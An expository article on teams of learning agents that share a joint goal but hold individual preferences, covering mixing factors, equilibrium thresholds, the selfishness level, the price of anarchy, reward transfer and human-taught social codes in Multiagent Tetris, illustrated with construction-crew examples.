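# Teams of AI agents with a joint goal and individual preferences

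## What a team with a joint goal and individual preferences is

In a team with a joint goal and individual preferences, agents work towards a shared goal while each keeps preferences of its own. An agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2018) gives the example of a construction crew that has to build one house. The crew members like different floor plans, and none of them wants to do more than a fair share of the work.

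The *joint goal* is the outcome that rewards every member of the team in the same way. For the crew, this is a finished house, because the client pays on completion and everybody gains whichever floor plan the house has. An agent's *individual preferences* are its likes and dislikes about the states the team passes through, or the methods it uses, on the way to the joint goal. Wanting an open kitchen is one such preference, and not wanting to carry bricks all week is another. Whether something is part of the joint goal or an individual preference depends on the task. If the client had ordered an open kitchen, it would be part of the joint goal, and the crew could only disagree about who does what.

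Teams with a joint goal and individual preferences are common. *Tasks for Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues, 2016) describes a couple who want to buy one car and four friends who want to take one trip, where a software agent could bargain for each traveller. The friends negotiate with the travel agency as a single party, but their own interests may conflict. For agents built on language models, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar case in which agents for different business units must meet one deadline, and their compromise may burden one unit more than the others.

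### Between full cooperation and a social dilemma

The classical theory of teams leaves such preferences out. Radner (2018), in the entry on teams in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers "with common interests and beliefs" who control different decisions and may have different information. Similarly, research on learning systems calls agents *fully cooperative* when they all receive the same reward. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that an agent in such a team cannot improve its own result without improving everyone else's. The members may still fail to coordinate, but their interests do not conflict.

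Their example is a pair of agents that collect resources scattered over a field. If both receive a reward whenever either one picks something up, and both receive a penalty for every time step, they do best by splitting the field between them. If the penalty stays the same but each agent is rewarded only for what it collects itself, one agent can get more reward by first going for the resource near the other, even if the whole job takes longer.

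A situation is *mixed-motive* when the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts nearly all human dealings in this class, including those inside a family, a workplace or a sports team. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a footballer who only wants the team to win, and so passes whenever a pass is more likely to lead to a goal. If players also get a bonus for each goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive. The player still wants to win but also wants to be the one who shoots, so teammates can no longer fully rely on that player to pass.

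The scoring bonus roughly fits the joint goal, since scoring helps win matches. Du and colleagues then change the story so that the opposing team's manager offers a much larger sum to the first player who scores an own goal. Each player now earns the most by doing something that loses the match for the team. This is a *social dilemma*, a mixed-motive situation in which individual incentives work against the group's result.

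The description of the construction crew is enough to classify it as mixed-motive. Whether the crew also faces a social dilemma depends on how large the individual stakes are, so we need numbers for those stakes to tell.

### The formal picture

Researchers usually describe such a team as a *Markov game* (another name is *stochastic game*). It has these parts:

- A set of states. A state s holds everything about the building site that matters for what can happen next: which walls stand, what material is left, how many days remain.
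- A set of actions for each of the n agents. The *joint action* **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists what all of them do in the same step.
- A transition rule T(s′ | s, **a**), the probability that the site moves from state s to state s′ after that joint action.
- Rewards, which are numbers that agents receive after each step.

*Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Durugkar, Liebman and Stone, 2020) fits individual preferences into this model with two kinds of reward. Every agent receives the same reward Rₑ(s, **a**, s′), where e stands for environment. Agent k also receives an individual reward Rₖ(s, aₖ, s′), which depends on its own action and on the resulting state. So the carpenter can dislike carrying bricks (its own action) or a wall that the mason has put up (the resulting state). If every Rₖ is zero, the team is fully cooperative.

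A designer can write down the agents' individual rewards, as Alkoby and colleagues did for Multiagent Tetris, a version of the video game in which each agent likes some pairs of neighbouring colours and dislikes others. Durugkar and colleagues instead start from how an agent would prefer to behave and infer a reward that would most likely produce that behaviour. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, describes a different setup, in which all team members receive the same list of results (for a house, say, cost, speed and daylight) but value the items differently.

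An agent's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each available action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* is a way to find a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that have brought more reward. It tries to maximize the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted, so it can accept a low reward now if that leads to high enough rewards later.

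This is harder when several agents learn at once, for two reasons that matter for teams. Each agent's teammates are part of its surroundings and keep changing as they learn, so a response that was once best may later be poor. Agents also can't tell from a shared reward which of them earned it. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of an agent that walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another one. The shared reward is positive, so the agent may learn to walk away. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, as Du and colleagues note, but they bring conflicts of interest.

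The last concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, two builders each decide whether to work or idle for a day. Each builder who works adds 3 to the shared reward, which both receive in full. Work is tiring, so it also reduces the individual reward of the builder who does it.

Suppose the cost of working is 2. If both builders work, each gets 6 − 2 = 4. A builder who idles while the other works gets 3, so neither wants to stop, and both working is the equilibrium. Now suppose the cost is 4. If both work, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If only one works, the idle builder gets 3 and the working one gets 3 − 4 = −1. If both idle, each gets 0. Each builder does better by idling, whatever the other does, so both idle, although each would get 2 if both worked.

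Only the second version is a social dilemma. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) sets out the usual test for two players, and the version with cost 4 meets every condition in it:

- Both prefer cooperating together (2) to defecting together (0).
- Both prefer cooperating together (2) to cooperating alone (−1).
- The pair earns more in total when both cooperate (4) than when only one does (2).
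- There is a temptation to defect, from greed (3 for defecting against a cooperator, where cooperating gives 2), from fear (0 for defecting against a defector, where cooperating gives −1), or from both.

The last condition fails at cost 2. The two versions have the same builders, task and shared reward, and differ only in the weight of the individual stake.

Disagreement about the floor plan is milder. Suppose the two builders earn a shared reward of 6 if they build to the same plan and no shared reward otherwise, and each gets 2 extra for working on its favourite plan. There are two equilibria, one on each plan, and both produce a complete house. The builders disagree only about who gets the extra 2. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course gives the everyday example of two friends who want to meet in town but cannot communicate, and who each slightly prefer a different spot.

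An equilibrium may not be best for the team, even when members have no individual preferences. Suppose the two builders get a shared reward of 6 if both use the crane, 4 if both use ladders, and 0 if they choose differently. Both using ladders is then an equilibrium too, since neither can improve the reward by switching alone. In *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?*, Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos (2025) state that when all members have identical preferences, every choice that is best for the team is a Nash equilibrium, but other choices can be Nash equilibria as well. When preferences differ, the best choice for the team may not be an equilibrium at all. In their freight example, shippers who each take the cheapest route cause congestion, which makes the total cost higher than the team could have achieved.

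### Two weights that are easy to confuse

A designer who builds such a team has to decide what each agent maximises, and this involves two separate questions.

Durugkar and colleagues weigh the joint goal against each agent's own preferences with a mixing factor α between 0 and 1. Agent k maximises αRₑ + (1 − α)Rₖ, where Rₑ is the reward for the joint goal and Rₖ is the reward for the agent's own preferences.

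*Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) considers how much weight an agent gives its teammates' preferences relative to its own. One example is road traffic, where a driver has its own destination but should not endanger or obstruct the other cars. In the paper, an agent maximises (1 − λ) times its own reward plus λ times a social reward, which combines all the agents' individual rewards, for example by summing them.

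The social reward consists of what the agents want individually, so it does not include a separate joint goal, such as a finished house. People mix up the two numbers because both seem to set how selfish an agent is.

For a team of two, one formula can hold both weights. If λ is the weight on the teammate's reward Rⱼ, the agent maximises αRₑ + (1 − α)[(1 − λ)Rₖ + λRⱼ]. Take a carpenter with three options for the week, with invented rewards:

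| Carpenter's choice | Shared reward | Carpenter's own reward | Mason's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the quickest schedule | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Build the kitchen the carpenter likes | 5 | 8 | −4 |
| Build the kitchen the mason likes | 5 | 3 | 8 |

With α = 0.9, the carpenter keeps to the schedule whether λ is 0 or 0.5, because the schedule is worth 7.4 to it and no alternative is worth more than 5.3. With α = 0.5, the schedule is worth only 5, and the carpenter abandons it. It builds its own favourite kitchen (worth 6.5) if λ = 0, and the mason's kitchen (worth 5.25) if λ = 0.5.

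The carpenter is far more considerate in the last case than in the one before, but the shared reward is still 5 when it could have been 8, so concern for teammates does not protect the joint goal. A high α also does not help the mason when the quickest schedule is one the mason hates.

### Five measures, and two plans for one house

Comparing ways of running such a team requires a definition of "better". Maisonhaute and colleagues stress that a system of several agents must be evaluated as a whole, because a gain for one agent may be a loss for another. Five numbers are useful for evaluating a team with both a joint goal and individual preferences.

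- **Attainment of the joint goal:** how much of the shared result the team achieves, in the units of the task.
- **Preference score:** one agent's individual rewards, added up over the whole run. The shared reward stays out of it.
- **Sum of the preference scores:** the utilitarian measure of how well the members fare.
- **Score of the worst-off agent:** the lowest preference score in the team. Du and colleagues trace this measure to the philosopher John Rawls.
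- **Part of the goal given up:** (G₀ − G) / G₀, where G₀ is the attainment of the team when it ignores preferences and G is its attainment when it respects them.

The fifth measure is related to the *price of fairness*. *The Price of Fairness*, by Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas, defines that as the relative loss of efficiency under a fair allocation, compared with the allocation that maximizes the sum of the players' utilities. The fifth measure instead concerns loss on the joint goal, and it can be negative if a team does better with preferences than without them.

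For example, a crew of three has to build a ten-room house before a deadline. The job includes 30 days of heavy work, so a fair share is 10 days each, and a member loses 1 point for every day beyond that. Members also get points for how much they like the floor plan.

Plan A is designed only to finish the job, without considering preferences. It uses an open floor plan, which is worth 8 points to the carpenter, 6 to the electrician and 0 to the mason. The mason is the fastest at heavy work and does 16 days of it, while the other two do 7 each. The mason's score is therefore 0 − 6 = −6. The crew finishes all ten rooms.

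Plan B uses a partly walled layout, which is worth 2 points to the carpenter, 2 to the electrician and 3 to the mason. Each worker does 10 days of heavy work. The mason's speed now helps less, and the crew finishes nine rooms.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Attainment of the joint goal | 10 rooms | 9 rooms |
| Preference scores (carpenter, electrician, mason) | 8, 6, −6 | 2, 2, 3 |
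| Sum of the preference scores | 8 | 7 |
| Score of the worst-off agent | −6 | 2 |
| Part of the goal given up | 0% | 10% |

Plan A does better on the joint goal, has the higher sum, and is preferred by two of the three members. Plan B is better for the mason and gives the worst-off agent a higher score, but it gives up one room in ten. Du and colleagues warn about cases like this, where the outcome with the highest sum may still be an unfair distribution, and suggest reporting a measure of inequality next to the sum. The designer or the client has to decide whether sparing the mason is worth losing a room, because no calculation can settle it.

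Using the sum or the worst-off score also assumes that a point means the same for every member. Suppose the open plan is really worth 5 points to the carpenter, who reports 8. On the true scores, plan A's sum is 5 + 6 − 6 = 5, and plan B wins with 7. The carpenter's exaggeration raises plan A's sum to 8 and puts it ahead. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues raise this danger for teams that give their preferences to a mediator to combine, since members may behave opportunistically even when they share a goal. Judging plans by the worst-off member has the same problem, because a member can gain by overstating how much they dislike a plan.

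## How much weight an agent can give its own preferences before the joint goal suffers

The two builders who choose between working and idling both work if a day's work lowers each builder's individual reward by 2, and both idle if it lowers it by 4. Each builder adds its shared reward to its individual reward, which leads to the same choices as a mixing factor α of 0.5 because both methods weight the two rewards equally. A different α would change the reduction at which the builders stop working, and Durugkar and colleagues derive that threshold.

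### The threshold for one agent

In the mixed reward αₖRₑ + (1 − αₖ)Rₖ, every member of the team can have its own mixing factor. The aim is to find the mixing factors for which the joint action with the highest shared reward is a Nash equilibrium. Start from that joint action, and let one agent consider switching to another action while its teammates stay with theirs. Two numbers describe the switch:

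- δ(a) is the change in the agent's individual reward. It is positive if the agent likes the switch.
- δ(e) is the change in the shared reward. It is zero or negative, because the team starts from the highest shared reward there is.

The condition then follows in three steps.

1. The agent stays if switching would lower its mixed reward: αδ(e) + (1 − α)δ(a) < 0.
2. Collecting the terms with α gives δ(a) < α[δ(a) − δ(e)].
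3. Dividing by the bracket gives α > δ(a) / (δ(a) − δ(e)).

In words, α must exceed the agent's private gain divided by the sum of that gain and the team's loss. A builder who idles saves the cost of working and reduces the shared reward by 3, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4 when work costs 2, and 4/(4 + 3) ≈ 0.57 when it costs 4. The builders' α is 0.5, so they work when the cost is 2 and idle when it is 4.

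Step 3 is only safe for switches that the agent likes. If a switch would leave the agent worse off by 5 and the team by 2, the formula gives a threshold of −5/(−5 + 2) ≈ 1.67. No α can reach that threshold, which implies that the agent would never stay, when in fact it would stay at any α. The error arises because the bracket is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. If the agent likes a switch that does not harm the joint goal, the threshold is exactly 1, so the agent will switch if it gives its own preferences any weight.

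For an example with two different agents, suppose a carpenter and a mason can each use prefabricated parts or make parts by hand. The shared reward depends on both choices:

| | Mason uses prefabricated parts | Mason works by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter uses prefabricated parts | 10 | 6 |
| Carpenter works by hand | 8 | 7 |

The carpenter and the mason both enjoy working by hand, which gives them individual rewards of 3 and 1. If the carpenter switches from the best joint action to working by hand, it gains 3 and lowers the team's reward by 2, so it needs an α above 3/5 = 0.6 to keep to the joint action. The mason gains 1 by switching and lowers the team's reward by 4, so it needs an α above 1/5 = 0.2.

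If the carpenter puts weight α = 0.7 on the joint goal and the mason puts α = 0.3, neither gains by switching. The carpenter gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 by staying and 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 by switching. The mason gets 3 by staying and 2.5 by switching. If both have α = 0.5, the average weight is the same, but the carpenter gets 5 by staying and 5.5 by switching, so the best joint action is no longer an equilibrium.

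An agent with more than two actions has one threshold for each action it might switch to, and its α must exceed the highest of them. The highest threshold may not belong to the action the agent likes most. Suppose the mason can also leave an hour early, which gains it 0.5 and loses the team 0.25. That is half of what the mason gains from working by hand, but the threshold is 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67, more than three times as high as before. Selfish acts that do little damage relative to the agent's gain are the hardest to rule out with a mixing factor.

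### Changing the units changes the threshold

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the private gain to the team's loss. If the designer records the carpenter's preferences on a scale ten times as large, the carpenter's gain from working by hand becomes 30 and its threshold rises from 0.6 to 30/32 ≈ 0.94. If the designer instead multiplies the shared reward by ten, the threshold falls to 3/23 ≈ 0.13. Adding a constant to either reward does not change the threshold, because the formula contains only differences between rewards.

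We can tell little about how selfish an agent is from a mixing factor α of 0.7 unless we also know the units of both rewards. This is a practical problem for the rewards that Durugkar and colleagues infer from an agent's preferred behaviour, because those rewards have no natural unit. A designer should fix the scales before choosing the mixing factors, for example by making the distance between each agent's best and worst individual outcomes equal to 1.

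### A good equilibrium among bad ones

The condition makes the best joint action an equilibrium, but Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there may be others. With α = 0.7 for the carpenter and 0.3 for the mason, both working by hand is also an equilibrium. The carpenter gets 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8 there, and would get only 4.2 if it alone switched back to prefabricated parts. The mason gets 2.8, and would get 2.4 if it alone switched back. The team can therefore get stuck at a shared reward of 7 when 10 is possible. A threshold of 0.2 was enough to make the best outcome stable, but the mason's α must exceed 0.5 before the worse equilibrium disappears. The mason then prefers prefabricated parts whatever the carpenter does, and the carpenter's best reply is to use them too.

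A team can do better when its members put less weight on the shared reward. Two builders who care only about the shared reward can get stuck using ladders, which bring them 4, although the crane would bring them 6. Suppose each builder also dislikes ladders, so that using one gives it an individual reward of −5. If α is the weight on the shared reward, a builder gets 4α − 5(1 − α) when both use ladders, and would get 0 by switching to the crane alone. It therefore switches if α is below 5/9, so the builders no longer get stuck on ladders and the team does better. In the experiments of Durugkar and colleagues, some teams that gave weight to individual preferences also did better at the task than teams that gave them none.

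The derivation also covers only a single step. Durugkar and colleagues note that it extends to a repeated game with the same conditions at each step. On a building site, however, today's action changes what is possible tomorrow, so the gain and the loss must include all the later effects of the switch. If the carpenter's handmade parts reduce the team's reward by 2, but only after twenty days, and the carpenter discounts rewards by 10% a day, that loss counts as about 0.24 today. The carpenter's threshold then rises from 0.6 to about 0.93.

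Durugkar and colleagues do not assume that learning agents will reach the equilibrium. Their result applies to agents that correctly predict both rewards, and a learning agent can easily misjudge its own effect on a shared reward. If the carpenter thinks working by hand reduces the shared reward by 1 when it really reduces it by 2, the carpenter will switch unless its α is above 0.75.

### The selfishness level of a game

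The mixing factor weighs an agent's preferences against the joint goal. Similarly, *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) weighs each player's own payoff against the *social welfare*, the sum of all players' payoffs, by adding w times the social welfare to that player's payoff. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest w at which some outcome with the highest social welfare is a Nash equilibrium.

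The builders with a work cost of 4 are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a social dilemma in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A builder who idles while the other works gets 3 instead of 2, but social welfare falls from 4 to 2. If each builder adds w times the social welfare to its own payoff, it keeps working when 2 + 4w ≥ 3 + 2w. The smallest w that satisfies this is 1/2, which is the selfishness level.

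Apt and Schäfer show how to calculate the selfishness level in general. For each switch from a social optimum that would benefit the player making it, they divide the player's gain by the loss in social welfare. They call this ratio the *appeal factor* of the switch, and for the builders it is 1/2. The selfishness level is the highest appeal factor among these switches. If there are several optima, the level is the smallest of their highest appeal factors. An optimum does not count if a player would gain by switching from it to another optimum. If every optimum in a finite game is excluded this way, the level is infinite.

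The condition on α has the same form, requiring α/(1 − α) to exceed the private gain divided by the team's loss, a ratio of 3/2 for the carpenter and 1/4 for the mason. The two approaches measure the loss differently. If working reduces each builder's payoff by 7, each gets 6 − 7 = −1 when both work and 0 when both idle. Both idling is then the social optimum and an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0, but nobody builds the house. A designer who wants the house has to use the threshold on α, which is 7/10.

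The selfishness level also depends on the size of the team. In an n-player prisoner's dilemma where a player who cooperates loses c and gives b to each of the others, Apt and Schäfer find a level of c/(b(n − 1) − c). The builders have b = 3 and c = 1, since a builder who works loses 4 but gets 3 back. With five builders instead of two, the level falls from 1/2 to 1/11, because each builder who works now benefits four others. In a *public goods game*, by contrast, the team splits the proceeds. Players pay into a pot, which is multiplied by m and divided equally among them. The level is then (1 − m/n)/(m − 1), which for m = 2 rises from 0.5 with four players to 0.8 with ten. So a larger team needs less concern for others when each member gets the full benefit of a contribution, as with a finished house, and more when the benefit is divided.

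In some games no finite share is enough. Apt and Schäfer prove this for their version of the tragedy of the commons, in which players overuse a shared resource.

Researchers express concern for others in several ways, so their weights are not directly comparable. If an agent maximises (1 − λ) times its own payoff plus λ times the social welfare, the builders need λ = 1/3. If the second term is λ times only the other builder's payoff, they need λ = 1/4. Both describe the same amount of concern as w = 1/2, and Apt and Schäfer give the conversion formulas.

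The selfishness level also depends on the units of payoff. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number doesn't change it, but multiplying only one player's generally does. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* avoids this problem by having agents care about the logarithm of each payoff, so that percentage changes count, although the purpose of its formula is to make cooperation fairer. If R is the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for defecting alone and S the payoff for cooperating alone, then cooperation is an equilibrium if λ is at least (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

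Logarithms need positive payoffs, so we add 2 to everything the builders get, which makes R = 4, T = 5 and S = 1. The threshold is then about 0.16, roughly half of the 1/3 they needed before. A builder who idles gains 25% but takes 75% from its partner, so idling is less attractive to anyone who cares about the partner at all. Multiplying one builder's payoffs by ten now has no effect on the threshold, but adding a different constant does. If we add 12 to the original payoffs instead of 2, the threshold is about 0.29. The designer therefore no longer has to worry about the units of the payoffs, but does have to decide what counts as zero.

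### When more concern makes the worst outcome worse

Apt and Schäfer prove that if a certain amount of concern makes a social optimum an equilibrium, any larger amount does too. But more concern can also stabilise bad outcomes, so making agents as considerate as possible is not necessarily the best design.

Researchers measure the harm to the joint goal with the *price of anarchy*, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. A value of 1 means nothing is lost. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) calculates how these ratios change when each player minimises (1 − λ) times its own cost plus λ times the total cost.

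In one of their examples, with numbers for a building site, four builders need a machine, and those who use the same machine split its hire cost evenly. A small machine costs 1 a day, a large one costs 8, and either could serve all four. If they all use the large one, each pays 2. A selfish builder would leave and hire the small machine for 1, and the others would soon follow. A builder with λ = 0.5 gives equal weight to its own cost and the total cost, which would rise from 8 to 9 if it left because the other three would keep the large machine. Staying costs it 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, and leaving costs it 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5, so it has no reason to leave. The four can therefore go on paying a total of 8 a day when the small machine would serve them all for 1.

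In cost-sharing games like this one, the price of anarchy is n/(1 − λ) for n players with the same λ, so it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. The other results depend on the type of game:

| Type of game | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents split the cost of what they use | 4 | 8 | no limit |
| Agents use resources that slow down in proportion to the number of users | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
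| The same, but each agent picks one resource from a common list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Agents pick resources, and each further resource adds less value | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The second row follows the formula (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ) and the third 4/(3 + λ). Chen and colleagues take both formulas from Caragiannis and co-authors (2010). The improvement in the third row holds only if agents make definite choices. If they choose among the resources at random, the total cost in the worst equilibrium can still be almost twice the minimum, however considerate they are. In the last row, agents maximise value, so the ratio compares the highest possible value with the value in the worst equilibrium.

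These numbers are worst cases over all games of a type, so a particular team may do much better. They also cover only the worst equilibrium. For the best equilibrium, the guarantees of Chen and colleagues improve as agents care more about others. In the second type of game, the price of stability is at most 2/(1 + λ), which falls from 2 to 1 as λ rises from 0 to 1. Both trends occur because considerate agents avoid moves that hurt others. They are more likely to stay in a good outcome, but they also find it harder to leave a bad one when the first agent to move would raise the total cost. Considerate agents therefore gain more from coordinating their moves, for example by agreeing to change machines on the same day.

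A team can also contain both considerate and selfish agents. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies road networks with so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic. Some drivers, such as benevolent self-driving cars, care only about total congestion, and the rest care only about their own travel time. In the worst case, this mixture causes more congestion than if all drivers were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1.

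This is not true of every mixture of altruistic and selfish agents. When each agent picks one resource from a common list, Chen and colleagues find that the upper limit on the price of anarchy falls steadily as the share of altruists rises, from 1.33 with none to 1.2 with half. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) look for the conditions under which altruistic drivers are certain to reduce congestion in a network they share with selfish drivers.

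### Making cooperation the best choice whatever the others do

A stricter requirement, which rules out bad equilibria, is that the actions producing the highest social welfare be *dominant*, meaning that each is its agent's best choice whatever the others do. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, count a social dilemma as resolved only when this requirement is met. They point out that even a single good equilibrium may not be enough, because an agent that expects a teammate to deviate may do better by deviating too. For example, if the mason works by hand, prefabricated parts from the carpenter lower the shared reward from 7 to 6, so no α makes prefabrication dominant for the carpenter.

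Willis and colleagues have agents sign a binding agreement instead of asking them to care about each other. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is still dominant. Their prisoner's dilemma is the builders' game with 1 added to every payoff, and its self-interest level is 3/4. At s = 3/4, an idle builder whose partner works gets 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−1) = 2, exactly what it gets by working. If it keeps any less, it prefers to work. The same holds when its partner idles.

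Agents in larger teams may have to give away much more of their reward. Suppose defecting still gains a player 1, and cooperating gives the others a total of 3, divided equally among them. The self-interest level is then 3/(3 + (n − 1)), which is 3/5 for three players and 1/4 for ten. Each player's stake in each teammate's reward still only needs to be a third as large as its stake in its own, but a player with nine teammates must give each of them 1/12 of its reward, or three quarters in total.

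Agents can keep more of their own reward if they know who affects whom. If three players sit in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, they can keep only 3/5 when they share the rest equally. But each can keep 3/4 if it gives the rest only to the neighbour whose cooperation it benefits from, however large the circle is. Willis and colleagues find the best pattern of transfers with linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the calculation is generally feasible only for small teams.

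Equal transfers cannot make the best outcome dominant if identical agents have to do different things. In one of the paper's examples, three players do best as a group when exactly two cooperate. If each player keeps 3/5 of its reward, all three of the best outcomes are equilibria, but the players still do not know which of them should defect. If they decide this in advance, unequal transfers can make the chosen outcome dominant, but each player then keeps only 3/11 of its reward. The approach also requires a reward that agents can transfer and that is worth the same to all of them, so it can work with money but not with a preference for open kitchens.

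All of these calculations assume a game with a single step or the same step repeated. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures the self-interest level in longer games by training agents with reinforcement learning. In one of these games, Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Agents that learned only from their own rewards did well in groups of two to four, but in groups of five to seven they stripped the patches and everyone ended up with less.

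The researchers started from such selfish agents and lowered s in stages, training for 9,000 rounds at each one. They estimated the self-interest level as the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best they measured. In one of the games with seven agents, the average total was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, and lowering s further did not improve it. The estimate is therefore 0.29, at which each agent gives its own reward two and a half times the weight it gives each teammate's.

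This estimate addresses two gaps in the one-step condition, since the game has many steps and the agents learn to cooperate. But it covers only one learning algorithm and five training runs. Agents at a lower s had also trained for longer, because each stage continued from the one before, so part of the improvement may come from the extra training. Results varied far more between runs at s = 0.33 than at s = 0.29, with standard deviations of 171 and 45. Just above the threshold, a team may cooperate in one run and fail in the next, so a designer should not set the weight right at the estimated limit.

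## Rules for taking teammates' preferences into account

With a mixing factor, a large enough private gain can still outweigh the team's loss. A team can instead adopt a *social code*, a rule for how much each agent must consider its own and its teammates' preferences when it acts. For example, a construction crew might agree that nobody changes the floor plan in a way a colleague dislikes, even if the change saves a day.

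Alkoby and colleagues designed Multiagent Tetris to study such codes. In ordinary Tetris, a player steers falling blocks into place, full rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for another block. In the multiagent version, agents take turns on the same board, each placing a fixed number of blocks per turn. Every agent's score depends on how many rows the whole team clears, so clearing rows is the joint goal.

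Each agent has preferences about which colours are next to each other. An agent's *affinity* for a board is the number of adjacent colour pairs it likes minus the number it dislikes. Strong likes and dislikes count twice, and pairs the agent is indifferent to do not count. For example, if an agent likes red next to blue and strongly dislikes blue next to green, its affinity for a board with six red-blue pairs and eight blue-green pairs is 6 − 2 × 8 = −10.

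The experiments used two agents and three colours:

| Adjacent colours | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | +1 | −2 |
| Green and blue | +2 | +1 |
| Red and blue | −1 | +2 |

Neither agent cares about pairs of the same colour. Both like green next to blue, so they only disagree about where to put red.

### Two codes, move by move

Alkoby and colleagues tested two codes. The *global* code forbids any move that lowers the sum of all agents' affinities. The *simple* code forbids any move that lowers another agent's affinity, however much the rest of the team gains.

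Suppose it is agent 1's turn and it has four possible moves. The effectiveness scores are invented and represent how much each move helps the team clear rows.

| Move | New pairs | Effectiveness | Change for agent 1 | Change for agent 2 | Global code | Simple code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two red-green | 9 | +2 | −4 | Forbids | Forbids |
| B | Two red-green, one green-blue | 7 | +4 | −3 | Permits | Forbids |
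| C | One red-blue | 5 | −1 | +2 | Permits | Permits |
| D | One green-blue | 4 | +2 | +1 | Permits | Permits |

With move B, agent 1 gains 1 for each red-green pair and 2 for the green-blue pair, or 4 in total. Agent 2 loses 4 on the red-green pairs and gets 1 back, for a net loss of 3. The global code allows the move because the sum rises by 1, but the simple code forbids it because agent 2 is worse off.

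The global code is sometimes stricter than the simple code. If agent 2 creates a single red-green pair, it loses 2 and agent 1 gains 1. The simple code permits this because only the agent making the move loses. The global code forbids it because the sum falls by 1. Whether the simple code permits a move also depends on whose turn it is. Agent 1 may create a red-blue pair, which only agent 1 dislikes, but agent 2 may not.

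Both codes apply to each move separately, which can prevent useful exchanges. Suppose agent 1 makes move B, and agent 2 then creates three red-blue pairs, so that agent 2 gains 6 and agent 1 loses 3. After both moves, agent 1 has a net gain of 1 and agent 2 has a net gain of 3, but the simple code forbids each move. The global code permits both, but it would also let agent 1 make move B ten times without giving agent 2 anything in return. Agent 1 would then gain 40 and agent 2 would lose 30.

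A code can also conflict directly with the joint goal. If agents count pairs after a full row disappears, clearing a row removes all the pairs in it. A row with four green-blue pairs is worth 8 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, so clearing it may break both codes.

### Teaching a code

A programmer could write either of these codes directly into the agents, because the preferences are known numbers. Alkoby and colleagues are interested in human norms, which are hard to write as an algorithm, differ from team to team and change over time. Their method, STAR (Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement), therefore has a human teammate teach the agents the code while the team works.

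STAR extends TAMER, an earlier method by Knox and Stone in which a person watches an agent and rates its actions as good or bad, and the agent learns to predict the ratings. A person who rates an action has its later consequences in mind, so the agent can treat the rating as a judgement of the action's long-term value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent would have to work out that value from delayed rewards.

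STAR adds a second channel for feedback. The person uses one set of buttons to rate how effective an action is and another to mark whether it is permissible. In the notation of the paper, the effectiveness Hₑ(s, a) of action a in state s can be any number, while the permissibility Hₛ(s, a) is either 1 or 0. The agent learns an estimate of each and chooses an action as follows:

1. It predicts the effectiveness of every available action and picks the highest.
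2. It checks that action against a *social filter*, which is its current estimate of Hₛ.
3. If the filter rejects the action, the agent tries the next most effective one, and continues until one passes.
4. It performs that action, and the learning algorithm receives it as an example of the most effective permissible action in that state.

With the four moves above, an agent without a filter would choose A. With a filter for the global code, it would reject A and choose B. With a filter for the simple code, it would reject both and choose C. It would not choose D, which would please both agents and has a sum 2 points higher than C's, because C is more effective. So even the global code only stops the sum of affinities from falling and does not maximise it.

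Alkoby and colleagues assume that every state has at least one permissible action, which the procedure requires. This assumption can fail in Tetris. If every column is topped with red and the next block is green, the block will create red-green pairs wherever it lands, so the global code forbids every placement that doesn't also clear a row. A designer who uses a filter therefore needs a fallback, such as choosing the least harmful action.

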